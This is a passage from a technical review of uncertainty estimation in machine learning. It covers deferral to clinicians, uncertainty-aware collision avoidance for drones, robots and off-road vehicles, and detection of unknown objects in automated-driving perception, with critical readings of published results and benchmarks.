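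Another experiment used real people's labels for small everyday photographs. The model and people together were right 96.3% of the time with learned deferral and 95.1% with separate confidence estimates. People alone were right about 95.2% of the time. But learned deferral sent 48% of the photographs to people, while the other method sent 21%, so the result does not show which method is more accurate for the same amount of human work.

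A learned rule can also use uncertainty estimates as its inputs. *DEGRE*, a 2026 conference paper by Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, describes a small network trained to predict when an ensemble would be wrong. The team chose its threshold by balancing a target accuracy of 99%, a target rejection rate of 5% and calibration error. On 12 collections of medical images, the network's AURC was 68% lower on average than that of the ensemble's ordinary confidence score. MC dropout variance usually did worse than the ordinary score.

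The source of this gain is unclear. The small network receives only the top probability and the entropy of the averaged prediction. In a two-class task, these two inputs rank cases identically and carry no extra information about disagreement within the ensemble. One of the largest improvements was on head scans, where the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 30 images. With five networks, the ordinary score left two errors among 25 retained images, and DEGRE left two among 28.

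A clinic's choice depends largely on whether it has records of its doctors' decisions alongside confirmed diagnoses. If it doesn't, a threshold is better because it can implement the same rule and staff can adjust it without retraining. For a clinic that has these records, a rule like CoDoC's is worth testing on the clinic's own patients against a plain threshold at the same referral rate.

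## Robots that slow down when collision risk is uncertain

A clinic can refer an uncertain image to an expert, but a moving robot has to choose its next action within a fraction of a second. The closest it can come to referral is to slow down or keep further away from obstacles. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that does this for robots learning by trial and error. Such a robot has to crash to learn what leads to a crash, and slow crashes do little damage, so it should move slowly while its collision predictions are uncertain and speed up as they improve.

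### How the uncertainty sets the speed

At each moment, the planner goes through the following steps.

1. Take a small greyscale camera image and a fixed list of possible motions for the next second or two. For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the list had 190 straight paths at different angles and speeds.
2. Give the image and one planned motion to several networks, each with several dropout masks. Each pass returns a score f.
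3. Calculate the mean m and the standard deviation s of these scores.
4. Calculate a cautious collision probability, P = L(m + λs). Here L is the logistic function, or sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability just as the two-class softmax does, and λ sets the degree of caution.
5. Calculate the cost of the motion at speed v, where w is the weight given to collisions:

   cost = task cost + P × w × v²

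6. Repeat this for every motion on the list, carry out the first action of the cheapest one, then take a new image and start again.

The networks differ because of bootstrapping: each trains on its own random sample of the robot's experience, drawn with replacement, and so misses about 37% of the examples. Their predictions tend to be similar in common situations and vary more in rare ones. Kahn and colleagues used 50 networks in simulation but could run only five in real time on the physical robots. They added MC dropout because a few bootstrapped networks often give a poor estimate of the spread in predictions, and dropout provides more samples with little extra computation.

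Suppose the mean score is −3, λ is 2, w is 5, the target speed is 1.6 m/s, and the task cost is simply (v − 1.6)². If P is the same at every speed, the total cost is lowest at a speed of 1.6 / (1 + 5P) m/s.

| Spread s | m + 2s | Cautious probability P | Chosen speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0.12 | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.34 m/s |

The mean prediction is the same in all three rows, so the fall in speed is due entirely to disagreement between the networks' predictions. A collision at 0.34 m/s has about a fourteenth of the energy of one at 1.3 m/s. In the real planner, P also varies between motions, so the robot can both slow down and steer towards a path where the networks' predictions agree.

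### Why the spread comes before the sigmoid

Measuring the spread of the scores before converting them to probabilities preserves disagreement that the sigmoid would hide, because the sigmoid is almost flat when the score is far from zero. Suppose half of the passes return −8 and half return −4. The scores have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, so adding two standard deviations gives −2, and L(−2) is 0.12. If the planner converted each score first, the probabilities would be 0.0003 and 0.018, with a mean of 0.009 and a standard deviation of 0.009, and adding two standard deviations would give only 0.027.

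This helps only if the disagreement is large compared with the mean. With a mean of −10 and the same spread of 2, the cautious probability is 0.0025 and the robot would hardly slow down. If the networks' outputs become more extreme on inputs far from their training data, as in the earlier example of sampled networks that agreed on an unfamiliar image, the robot can still drive into an obstacle without slowing down much.

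### Fewer fast crashes, but slower learning

Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a real quadrotor and a one-tenth-scale toy car. Each trial compared planners with different values of λ, including λ = 0, which ignores uncertainty. They counted crashes during training, so the results show how safely the robots learned, but not how safely they would operate once trained.

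| Trial | Target speed | λ in the uncertainty-aware version | Runs per setting | Flights or drives per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadrotor | 0.5 m/s | Several values | 5 | 400 |
| Real quadrotor | 1.6 m/s | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Toy car | 1.2 m/s | 1 | 2 | 200 |

In simulation, the quadrotor had to fly past a single cylinder. With λ = 0, it approached its target speed but collided at high speed during training. Raising λ made collisions slower and fewer, but it also slowed learning, and at high values the quadrotor never reached the best task performance. Raising the collision weight w without using uncertainty did not make training safer.

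To test whether any penalty would make the robot safer by slowing it down, the team replaced λs with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and task performance worse, while 100 made training much safer but left the quadrotor performing very poorly. This is good evidence that the spread carried information about the surroundings. A constant raises the score of every motion equally, so it cannot favour the motions the networks agree on. However, the team tested no constants between 10 and 100, and one in that range might have done better.

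The real quadrotor began with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, and then learned to fly around one obstacle. With λ = 2 it had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but it took longer to approach its target speed and had not reached it by the end. The pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and these interventions counted as collisions, so the totals depend partly on the pilot's judgement.

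The toy car was allowed to hit things at full speed. With λ = 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than the baseline, and its final speed was comparable. By the end, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision. The 13% reduction is weak evidence because it comes from only two runs of each version. If 100 of the baseline's 400 drives had ended in a fast crash, a 13% reduction would be 13 crashes, and chance would typically produce a difference of about 12. The comparison is even less certain because drives within a run share the same networks.

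### Avoiding unfamiliar pedestrians

Slowing down is not always safe. A car that stops on a motorway may cause a collision, and so may a robot that stops in the path of someone moving quickly. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, therefore removed speed from the uncertainty term. Their simulated vehicle chooses among 11 motions with different headings by minimising

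cost = λᵥ × variance of P + 25 × mean of P + 2 × time to goal

where P is now the predicted collision probability on each pass and λᵥ reaches 200 by the end of training. High uncertainty in one direction makes the vehicle turn away from it. The predictions come from five networks with a memory for recent observations, each sampled 20 times with dropout. The 100 passes take 32 milliseconds on average.

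Lütjens and colleagues trained the system with one moving obstacle and then changed what the vehicle could observe. The uncertainty in the table is the variance summed over the 11 motions. The baseline is the same system with λᵥ set to zero.

| Test | Uncertainty | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
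| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The uncertainty rose in all four unfamiliar conditions, but its size did not predict the benefit. Dropping observations raised uncertainty more than hiding the velocity did, but accounting for that uncertainty did not clearly reduce collisions, although the baseline took longer to reach its goal. An uncertainty penalty can change the vehicle's direction only if some directions are less uncertain than others.

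More worryingly, the system's uncertainty did not rise significantly when the obstacles' behaviour changed, although this was the kind of danger it was meant to recognise. The team trained the vehicle with obstacles that cooperate to avoid a collision and tested it with ones that do not, like a pedestrian who refuses to give way. One possible explanation is that the networks had seen similar motion before, because cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when they are far away. Another is that dropout gave overconfident estimates. Measuring the variance after the sigmoid may also have hidden some of the disagreement.

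Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a threshold instead. When uncertainty is high and the robot is approaching someone nearby, it switches from its learned behaviour to a standard collision-avoidance method that treats people as 1.5 times their real size. The table shows the share of collisions this prevented in simulation, compared with never switching.

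| Change from training | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy observations | 100% | 79% |
| More people | 81% | 59% |
| Faster people | 56% | 16% |
| Noisy actions | 6% | 0% |

With noisy actions, the robot does not move quite as commanded, as on a slippery floor. Switching methods may not help much because the robot will also carry out the new commands inexactly. The good results in the first two rows also depended on careful tuning. Flögel and colleagues set the thresholds by hand after studying how uncertainty responded to these same changes, and they trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 but used 0.5 to estimate uncertainty. Another robot would therefore probably need new thresholds.

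### Drones in mines and forests

*Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to a small drone with a depth camera. Its planner, ORACLE, scores 64 motions, accounting for uncertainty in both the network and the drone's estimates of its own speed and turning rate. It runs the network with five dropout masks and, for each mask, five slightly different values of speed and turning rate. The collision cost of a motion is the mean over all these predictions plus α times their standard deviation. ORACLE discards every motion whose cost is much higher than the lowest one, then picks the remaining motion closest to the goal direction. Because it filters by collision cost first, progress toward the goal cannot outweigh a high risk of collision.

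In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues compared ORACLE with a version that ignored both kinds of uncertainty. With familiar obstacles and perfect speed estimates, neither version crashed in 20 flights. They then introduced new obstacles and made the drone underestimate its speed by 1 m/s while flying at about 1.25 m/s. The version that ignored uncertainty crashed in all 20 flights, after 26 seconds on average. ORACLE crashed in 10, and its flights averaged 63 seconds out of a possible 100. The test changed the obstacles and the speed estimate together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dropout. A real drone using ORACLE also flew along an obstacle-filled corridor and through 110 metres of a dark mine, but these flights were not compared with another planner.

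Forests proved harder. In *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots*, Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis (2023) added a way of compressing depth images that preserves thin obstacles such as branches. In *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025) tested a planner that combined this compression with ORACLE's approach. In a dense Finnish spruce forest, the planner completed only five of 15 flights of 60 metres. Their improved system completed all 15 flights at each of two speeds, 1 m/s and 1.3 m/s, and 12 of 15 in a forest with more undergrowth.

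The improved system averages the predictions of three networks and still allows for errors in the drone's estimate of its own motion. But it also has better depth images, faster computation, sideways movement and a separate safety check. The check divides the depth image into sectors and blocks every motion towards a sector where an obstacle is too close, whatever the networks predict. Del Col and colleagues call this check essential because the networks sometimes proposed unsafe motions in cluttered or unfamiliar places. The remaining problem was that the camera missed some thin branches completely. Better uncertainty estimates would not have solved this, because if a branch is not in the depth image, every sampled network may predict that the path is clear, and the safety check can't detect the branch either.

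Low speed helped even without such estimates. In the same spruce forest, another group's laser-guided drone had completed all 15 flights at a target speed of 1 m/s but only 5 of 15 at 2 m/s.

### Uncertainty and speed off the road

Recent work on off-road vehicles suggests that the planner should penalise uncertainty only where it could cause harm. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) predict a range of possible future positions for a full-size vehicle and calculate the cost over that range. A vehicle moving fast across an open field has a very uncertain position but little to hit, while the same uncertainty beside a tree is dangerous. For this reason, they found a direct penalty on uncertainty hard to tune. Their earlier software limited speed according to the distance and density of hazards, which made the vehicle too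 slow, partly because the rules took little account of direction. They report that the new planner is faster and safer. However, it mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, so it may not become more cautious on terrain unlike its training data.

Kahn and colleagues had partly avoided this problem by measuring uncertainty about the collision itself. In an open field, their networks could all predict that a collision was unlikely even if the robot's exact path was uncertain. *ProTrav* (2026) similarly measures uncertainty about the difficulty of the terrain. It generates many plausible versions of the ground surface, scores how difficult each one would be to cross, and combines the mean and standard deviation of those scores in the planner.

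*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) predicts a distribution of costs for each patch of ground around an all-terrain vehicle. It reduces each distribution to one number with conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over the worst share of outcomes. Suppose one patch is certain to have a cost of 2, while another has a 90% chance of a cost of 1 and a 10% chance of a cost of 11. Both have a mean of 2, but the second averages 6 over the worst 20% of outcomes, so a cautious planner avoids it.

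The vehicle travelled around a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres. An operator intervened if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress.

| System | Interventions | Of which for collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cost, mean only | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned cost, risk-averse | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Learned cost without filling in hidden terrain | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |

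Risk aversion lowered the average speed by 6%. When the planners met a group of traffic cones, which were absent from the training data, the mean-only planner chose a path through them, while the risk-averse one went around them on the grass. But one intervention more or fewer would change the ranking of these systems. The cost distribution comes from a single network, which is not guaranteed to give a wider distribution for unfamiliar objects, although it did for the cones. Triest and colleagues suggest that a more principled uncertainty estimate might work better in unfamiliar conditions.

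### When caution stops the robot

Kahn and colleagues warned that if the uncertainty is too high, a robot will be "perpetually scared" and perform badly. They gave this as one possible reason their real quadrotor did not reach its target speed. In the worked example, the robot still moves at 0.27 m/s when the cautious probability is 1. Raising the collision weight from 5 to 50 would reduce that speed to 0.03 m/s, which is almost a standstill.

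Learning can make this worse, because the networks take the planned motion as an input and may remain uncertain about fast motions until the robot has tried some. If the uncertainty prevents the robot from trying them, it never collects the data that would reduce the uncertainty. Lütjens and colleagues therefore started the uncertainty penalty λᵥ at −50,000, which rewards uncertain actions early in training, and gradually raised it to 200. In a difficult test with an obstacle close to the start, the vehicle collided in 80% of runs with a constant penalty, while the changing penalty led to a much better policy. Rewarding uncertainty is harmless in simulation, but on a real robot it would encourage the crashes that Kahn and colleagues wanted to prevent.

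Triest and colleagues adjust the planner's risk limit while the vehicle is driving. The limit rises gradually if the vehicle falls below a set speed and drops if the vehicle exceeds a second set speed. This can free a vehicle that has stopped because of a false alarm. However, the rule depends only on speed, so it would also raise the risk limit when the vehicle has slowed down for a real hazard.

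A drone can also lose progress by switching rapidly between left and right turns, as Del Col and colleagues saw theirs do in dense branches. They added a rule that detects this switching and favours keeping the same direction. When no path had enough clearance, the drone stopped and rotated until it found one. On some flights, it flew a loop to escape a dead end.

Strict safety margins can also block a robot. Suppose a person is walking down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide, and the planner must keep the robot's centre at least 0.5 + 2σ metres away, where σ is the uncertainty of the person's position. A σ of 0.25 metres leaves a strip half a metre wide on each side, but at 0.5 metres the margin reaches both walls and the robot has to wait. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, turn the uncertainty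 of pedestrian predictions into similar constraints and include offline tests with unfamiliar walking patterns in a narrow corridor.

A robot can also respond to uncertainty by gathering information. *Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (2026) describes a robot whose view is partly blocked by the object it is moving. The robot avoids areas where the predicted collision cost is high, and tends to look for a better view when the variance is high. This might prevent some unnecessary stops if the robot can safely move to get that view.

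### A cost, a stop rule or a novelty detector

A hard stop rule stops the robot at a threshold instead of slowing it gradually. If the robot in the worked example stopped whenever P exceeded 0.5, it would travel at its full 1.6 m/s when P was 0.49 and stand still when P was 0.51. The cost function gives speeds of 0.46 and 0.45 m/s at those values of P. The gradual response is less sensitive to small errors in the estimate of P and avoids repeated stopping and starting near the threshold.

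A stop rule applies no matter how much time the robot would save by ignoring it, and engineers can test it separately from the planner. It also need not depend on the planner's predictions. *GONet* (2018) describes a network that judges from camera images whether the way ahead is passable and can stop a robot before it hits something or falls down stairs. The forest drone's safety check measures distances directly and removes only the dangerous directions, so the drone can often keep moving.

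A novelty detector checks whether the current image resembles the training data, without predicting a collision. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder as the detector, similar to the one Leibig and colleagues tried on retinal photographs. Their robot uses its collision network in familiar surroundings and returns to a simple, safe behaviour when the image is novel. In familiar types of environment, it travelled 50% faster than with the safe behaviour alone. They chose a separate detector because they doubted that dropout and bootstrapping would give accurate uncertainties for inputs very different from the training data. The vehicle that failed to recognise uncooperative obstacles suggests they were right. Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2021), in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, later published three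 image collections for testing detectors that could trigger avoidance.

But novelty differs from danger. A new poster on a wall may look unfamiliar without being in the way, while a person in a familiar corridor may move in ways that are hard to predict. A detector that uses only the image also gives the same output for every motion the robot might make, so it can trigger caution but cannot help the robot choose where to go. Lütjens and colleagues add that suddenly switching to a backup controller can make the ride uncomfortable and the vehicle unpredictable to others. Kahn and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on a backup controller that engineers would have to design for every unsafe situation.

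*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) combines parts of these approaches. It measures the epistemic uncertainty of a learned model of how the robot's surroundings will change, and treats regions of high uncertainty as off limits. The system then works backwards from those regions to find actions that avoid them, so it can intervene before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation. Unlike a direct distance check, this method requires the uncertainty estimate to rise when a situation is unfamiliar.

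## Flagging uncertain perception in automated driving

Most of the robots above chose their motion almost directly from an image. Automated cars have usually divided the work among modules. Perception labels and locates what the sensors record, prediction forecasts how other road users will move, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. Each module uses the previous module's output, so a perception error can affect steering and braking.

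### Passing uncertainty down the pipeline

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argues that each module should pass on probabilities instead of a single answer. It cites the first death in a car with driver assistance, in which the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the error carried through to motion planning. In the paper's main example, which is hypothetical, an oncoming car is about to turn across the automated car's path, but the perception software fails to detect its flashing indicator.

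Suppose perception gives a probability of 0.7 that a car's indicator is off and 0.3 that it is flashing, and that 90% of cars with a flashing indicator turn, compared with 5% of the others. If perception passes on only its best guess, "off", the predicted chance of a turn is 5%. If it passes on both probabilities, the chance is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 30%, which is high enough for the planner to slow down. But this helps only if perception reports its uncertainty. If it wrongly gives "off" a probability of 0.99, the predicted chance of a turn rises only to 6%.

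The format of the uncertainty passed to the prediction module also matters, because a map with a separate uncertainty for each pixel does not record which pixels change label together. If half of the sampled networks label a shape as a pedestrian and half label it as a signpost, all of its pixels change label together, and the prediction module needs that information. Passing on complete samples would preserve it, but McAllister and colleagues doubt that this would be fast enough in a moving car, and they describe the choice of representation as an open problem. They also knew of no work in which a scene-prediction module accepted uncertain inputs.

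One argument for preferring Bayesian networks to ensembles is that uncertainties from an ensemble cannot always be combined meaningfully across modules. This objection seems weak in practice, since a module could pass on the outputs of five ensemble members just as it would five dropout samples.

### Labelling every pixel

Semantic segmentation, a common perception task, gives every pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015) applied MC dropout to this task in *Bayesian SegNet*. Each pixel is labelled with the class that has the highest average probability over the passes. The variance of each class's probability is the uncertainty for that class, and the mean of these variances is the pixel's overall uncertainty.

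Kendall and colleagues trained one version on 367 street images from CamVid, a collection of driving scenes with 11 classes, and tested it on another 233. Uncertainty was high along borders between objects, on distant or partly hidden objects, and on objects that resemble another class, as cyclists resemble pedestrians. It was also higher for classes rare in the data, such as signs and cyclists, than for common ones such as road and sky.

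The network labelled 86.7% of CamVid pixels correctly, and 98.5% of the half with the lowest uncertainty, so the other half contained about 94% of the errors. Uncertainty ranked pixels very well by how likely they were to be wrong, but many of those errors probably lie along borders, where a mistake of a few pixels rarely affects the driving. As with the lesion outlines, uncertain pixels alone do not identify a serious problem.

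The paper is also known for reporting that modelling uncertainty improves segmentation by 2% to 3%. That figure comes from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, where three networks gained 1.4, 1.8 and 3.2 points of mean intersection over union (mIoU), the Jaccard index averaged over classes. On CamVid, a dataset of street scenes, a smaller version of the network reached an mIoU of 46.4% without dropout. Training with dropout in the middle layers raised this to 55.7% with one ordinary pass, and averaging 50 sampled passes gave 55.8%. Nearly all of the improvement on CamVid therefore came from training with dropout, and the main benefit of sampling was the uncertainty map.

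Ten samples took 90 milliseconds per frame, compared with 35 for the ordinary network. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 2.7 metres in 90 milliseconds.

### Scoring uncertainty by patches

Nobody can label the correct uncertainty for a pixel, so Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, check whether high uncertainty coincides with errors. They divide each image into 4-by-4-pixel patches. A patch is accurate if more than half of its pixels are classified correctly, and uncertain if its average uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

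| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70 | 20 |
| Inaccurate | 2 | 8 |

The three metrics are

p(accurate | certain) = 70 / (70 + 2) = 0.97

p(uncertain | inaccurate) = 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80

PAvPU = (70 + 8) / 100 = 0.78

PAvPU, short for "patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty", is the share of patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain.

Mukhoti and Gal tested DeepLab-v3+, then one of the best segmentation networks, on Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes from European cities. They compared an ordinary version with versions using MC dropout and concrete dropout, which learns the dropout rates during training. They set each method's uncertainty threshold to its average uncertainty on the validation images.

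| Method and uncertainty measure | p(accurate, given certain) | p(uncertain, given inaccurate) | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| MC dropout, predictive entropy | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.786 |
| Concrete dropout, predictive entropy | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 0.963 | 0.672 | 0.827 |
| Concrete dropout, mutual information | 0.967 | 0.707 | 0.853 |

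With predictive entropy, MC dropout flagged 90% of the inaccurate patches as uncertain, while the ordinary network flagged 71%. The published figures imply that MC dropout flagged fewer patches overall, about 29% compared with about 39% for the ordinary network.

PAvPU is less useful than the other two metrics because it penalizes an unnecessary flag as much as a missed error, and errors are rare. In the invented example, a network that never flagged anything would score 0.90, higher than 0.78. In the real results, roughly 8% to 10% of the Cityscapes patches were inaccurate, so marking every patch as certain would give a PAvPU of about 0.9, higher than any method in the table. This also explains why mutual information has the higher PAvPU although it missed about a third of the inaccurate patches.

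Of the two uncertainty measures, predictive entropy was high along the edges of cars and pedestrians, while mutual information was high inside objects that the network confused, such as the bonnet of the car carrying the camera. The mutual information map would probably be easier to use in a planner that has to detect unfamiliar objects.

### Matching boxes from different samples

An object detector draws a box around each object and assigns the object a class. Comparing samples is harder here than in segmentation, where pixel 500 is the same place in every pass. The fifth box in one pass may surround a different object from the fifth box in the next, and some passes may miss an object. The software therefore has to match boxes that surround the same object before it can measure how much the predictions vary.

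*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) groups boxes from repeated passes if their Jaccard index is at least 0.95. This threshold is strict, since two boxes 100 pixels wide and equally tall have an index of only 0.90 if one is shifted 5 pixels sideways from the other. In one image, 42 passes produced 393 boxes, which formed 29 groups, whereas a single pass had found nine objects. A looser threshold of 0.8 often merged neighbouring objects in cluttered scenes. If two parked cars fall into one group, the average box sits between them and the position looks very uncertain, even if every pass located both cars exactly.

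Each group gives a class uncertainty, which is the entropy of its averaged class probabilities, and a position uncertainty, which is the variance of its box coordinates. A distant car may be easy to classify but hard to locate precisely, while an unusual vehicle nearby may be easy to locate but hard to classify. An object with an uncertain position calls for a wider margin around it, and an uncertain class makes the object's next movement harder to predict.

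The team tested whether class uncertainty could identify unknown objects, which the detector tends to mistake for known ones. They used 30,000 computer-generated images of rooms, in which 100 of the 182 kinds of object were unknown to the detector. The F₁ score in the table combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of known objects detected.

| Detector | F₁ score | Unknown objects detected as known ones |
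|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.220 | 18,331 |
| Ordinary, rejecting high entropy | 0.227 | 12,638 |
| Dropout, 10 passes, same F₁ as ordinary | 0.220 | 8,225 |
| Dropout, 10 passes, best F₁ | 0.270 | 20,991 |
| Dropout, 42 passes, best F₁ | 0.309 | 32,034 |

At the same F₁ score, dropout reduced these errors by 55%. Ordinary softmax entropy achieved more than half of that reduction without sampling. When the threshold was instead set to maximize the F₁ score, dropout found more known objects than the ordinary detector but also made more errors on unknown ones. More passes increased these errors because each pass could draw another box around something irrelevant.

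A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (Miller, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018), compared rules for grouping the boxes. The table gives the average of the share of correct detections rejected and the share of wrong detections accepted, at the best threshold. The wrong detections are all of unknown objects, either in underwater scenes or in everyday photographs similar to the training data.

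| Grouping rule | Underwater scenes | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 16.2% | 23.5% |
| Similar corner positions | 12.7% | 22.7% |
| Overlap of at least 0.95 | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Overlap of at least 0.95 and same class | 9.9% | 17.8% |

With a poor grouping rule, sampling brought almost no benefit on everyday photographs. Even with the best rule, the error rate on these photographs was nearly twice as high as on underwater images. The everyday photographs are the relevant test for driving because a car is much more likely to meet an unknown object in a familiar street than in a strange setting.

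### Two kinds of uncertainty in lidar

Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018) trained a network to detect vehicles in lidar data from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and tested it on 2,010 frames. One part of the network proposes candidate regions, and later layers classify each region and adjust its box. Only these later layers use dropout, so all 40 samples for a region refer to the same candidate and detections don't have to be matched across samples. A separate output estimates the noise in the box coordinates, as in Kendall and Gal's method.

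| Version | F₁ score | Correlation between position uncertainty and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.634 | – |
| Dropout sampling only | 0.625 | −0.03 |
| Noise output only | 0.651 | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.636 | – |

For the F₁ scores, a detection counts as correct if its overlap with the real vehicle is at least 0.5. Noise uncertainty grew with distance because fewer laser points hit a distant vehicle. It was also higher at hidden corners than at visible ones. Epistemic uncertainty was almost unrelated to distance. It was higher for inaccurate boxes, for detections of vehicles that did not exist, and for vans and trucks, which were rare in the training data.

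Dropout sampling slightly reduced accuracy and ran at 0.3 frames per second. At 30 m/s, a car would travel 100 metres before one frame's result was ready. Feng and colleagues call this infeasible for driving and suggest using epistemic uncertainty to choose new training data instead. The noise estimate needs only one pass through the network, so a car could use it immediately, for example to track other vehicles.

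A box detector can also miss an object in every sampling pass, which leaves no box to attach an uncertainty to. Segmentation avoids this problem because it gives every pixel a score, and the main tests for detecting unknown objects on roads use segmentation.

### Does uncertainty reveal unknown objects?

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) compares ways of finding objects that do not belong to any training class. Some test images are Cityscapes scenes with animals, furniture and other objects pasted in. Others are real photographs of small hazards on German roads, from the Lost and Found dataset. All the methods used versions of DeepLab trained on Cityscapes.

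The table gives average precision (AP), the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unknown object, averaged over thresholds. Random flagging would score 0.3% on the real hazards and 2.5% on the pasted objects. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the pixels in unknown objects.

| Method | AP, real hazards | False alarms, real hazards | AP, pasted objects | False alarms, pasted objects | Ordinary segmentation, mIoU |
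|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 2.9% | 44.8% | 15.4% | 39.8% | 80.3% |
| MC dropout, mutual information | 9.8% | 38.5% | 48.7% | 15.5% | 73.8% |
| Extra "unknown" class | 10.3% | 22.1% | 45.0% | 19.4% | 70.4% |
| Rarity of internal features | 4.3% | 47.2% | 62.1% | 17.4% | 80.3% |

Dropout clearly outperformed softmax entropy, which supports the claim that epistemic uncertainty helps with unfamiliar objects. But to catch 95% of the real hazard pixels, it would also flag more than a third of the ordinary scene. Segmentation was also worse with dropout, although Mukhoti and Gal lost only about one point of mIoU with the same technique. Blum and colleagues concluded that no method they tested was accurate enough for safety-critical use.

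Dropout did worse on a later benchmark, *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021). The benchmark has 100 street images from the web, containing 26 kinds of unknown object, and 327 images of obstacles, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, on varied road surfaces. It scores pixels and also counts how many obstacles each method finds. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap with the flagged area exceeds 0.25, and a flagged region is a false alarm if no more than a quarter of it covers a real obstacle.

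| Method | AP, web images | AP, road obstacles | Obstacles found, of 388 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 28.0% | 15.7% | 133 | 1,494 |
| MC dropout | 28.9% | 3.7% | 37 | 2,782 |
| Ensemble | 17.7% | 1.1% | 53 | 3,758 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 37.2% | 102 | 743 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 85.1% | 252 | 151 |

MC dropout found fewer than a tenth of the obstacles and raised 8.5 false alarms per image. If anything, these results overstate its performance, because each method used the threshold that gave the best pixel-level F₁ score on the test images. The benchmark allows different underlying networks, so dropout may not account for the whole gap between methods.

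The varied road surfaces are a likely cause of the failure. On Lost and Found images, which come from the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, MC dropout had a higher AP than softmax (36.2% against 30.1%). Sampled networks can disagree about an unfamiliar road surface just as they can about an unfamiliar object. They may also all agree on the wrong label for the object, like the three classifiers that agreed on an image far from their training data.

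The more successful methods did not rely on sampling the weights. Image resynthesis rebuilds the scene from the predicted labels and compares it with the original. If the network labels a tree stump as road, the rebuilt image shows road where the stump should be. Maximised entropy trains the network to spread its softmax probabilities evenly across its classes when it sees objects outside them, using extra images of such objects. After this training, ordinary softmax entropy from a single pass can detect unknown objects very well.

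The choice of examples matters. Blum and colleagues had tried a similar method using only the unlabelled regions of Cityscapes, and its AP on real hazards was 1.7%. They also warned that a network trained to separate one collection from another may fail on a third, so they kept most test images secret and planned to add new objects every three months. Maximised entropy scored lower on their real hazards than on the newer benchmark, with an AP of 44.3% on the public validation images.

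### Fog, night and new places

Blum and colleagues tested whether uncertainty still identifies wrong labels when the whole image changes, as it does in a new city or heavy fog. They used a mixture of foggy scenes and street images from many parts of the world. Segmentation quality, measured by mIoU, was far lower than on Cityscapes, falling from 80.3% to 45.5% for the ordinary network and from 73.8% to 30.3% for the MC dropout network.

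Predictive entropy from MC dropout had a higher AP for finding misclassified pixels than softmax entropy, 73.8% against 68.4%. However, AP tends to rise when errors are more common, and the dropout network made more of them. On Youden's index, which does not depend on the number of errors, softmax entropy scored slightly higher, 0.435 against 0.416. Dropout therefore made pixel classification less accurate and showed no clear advantage in ranking errors. The published scores combine fog with new places, so their separate effects are unknown.

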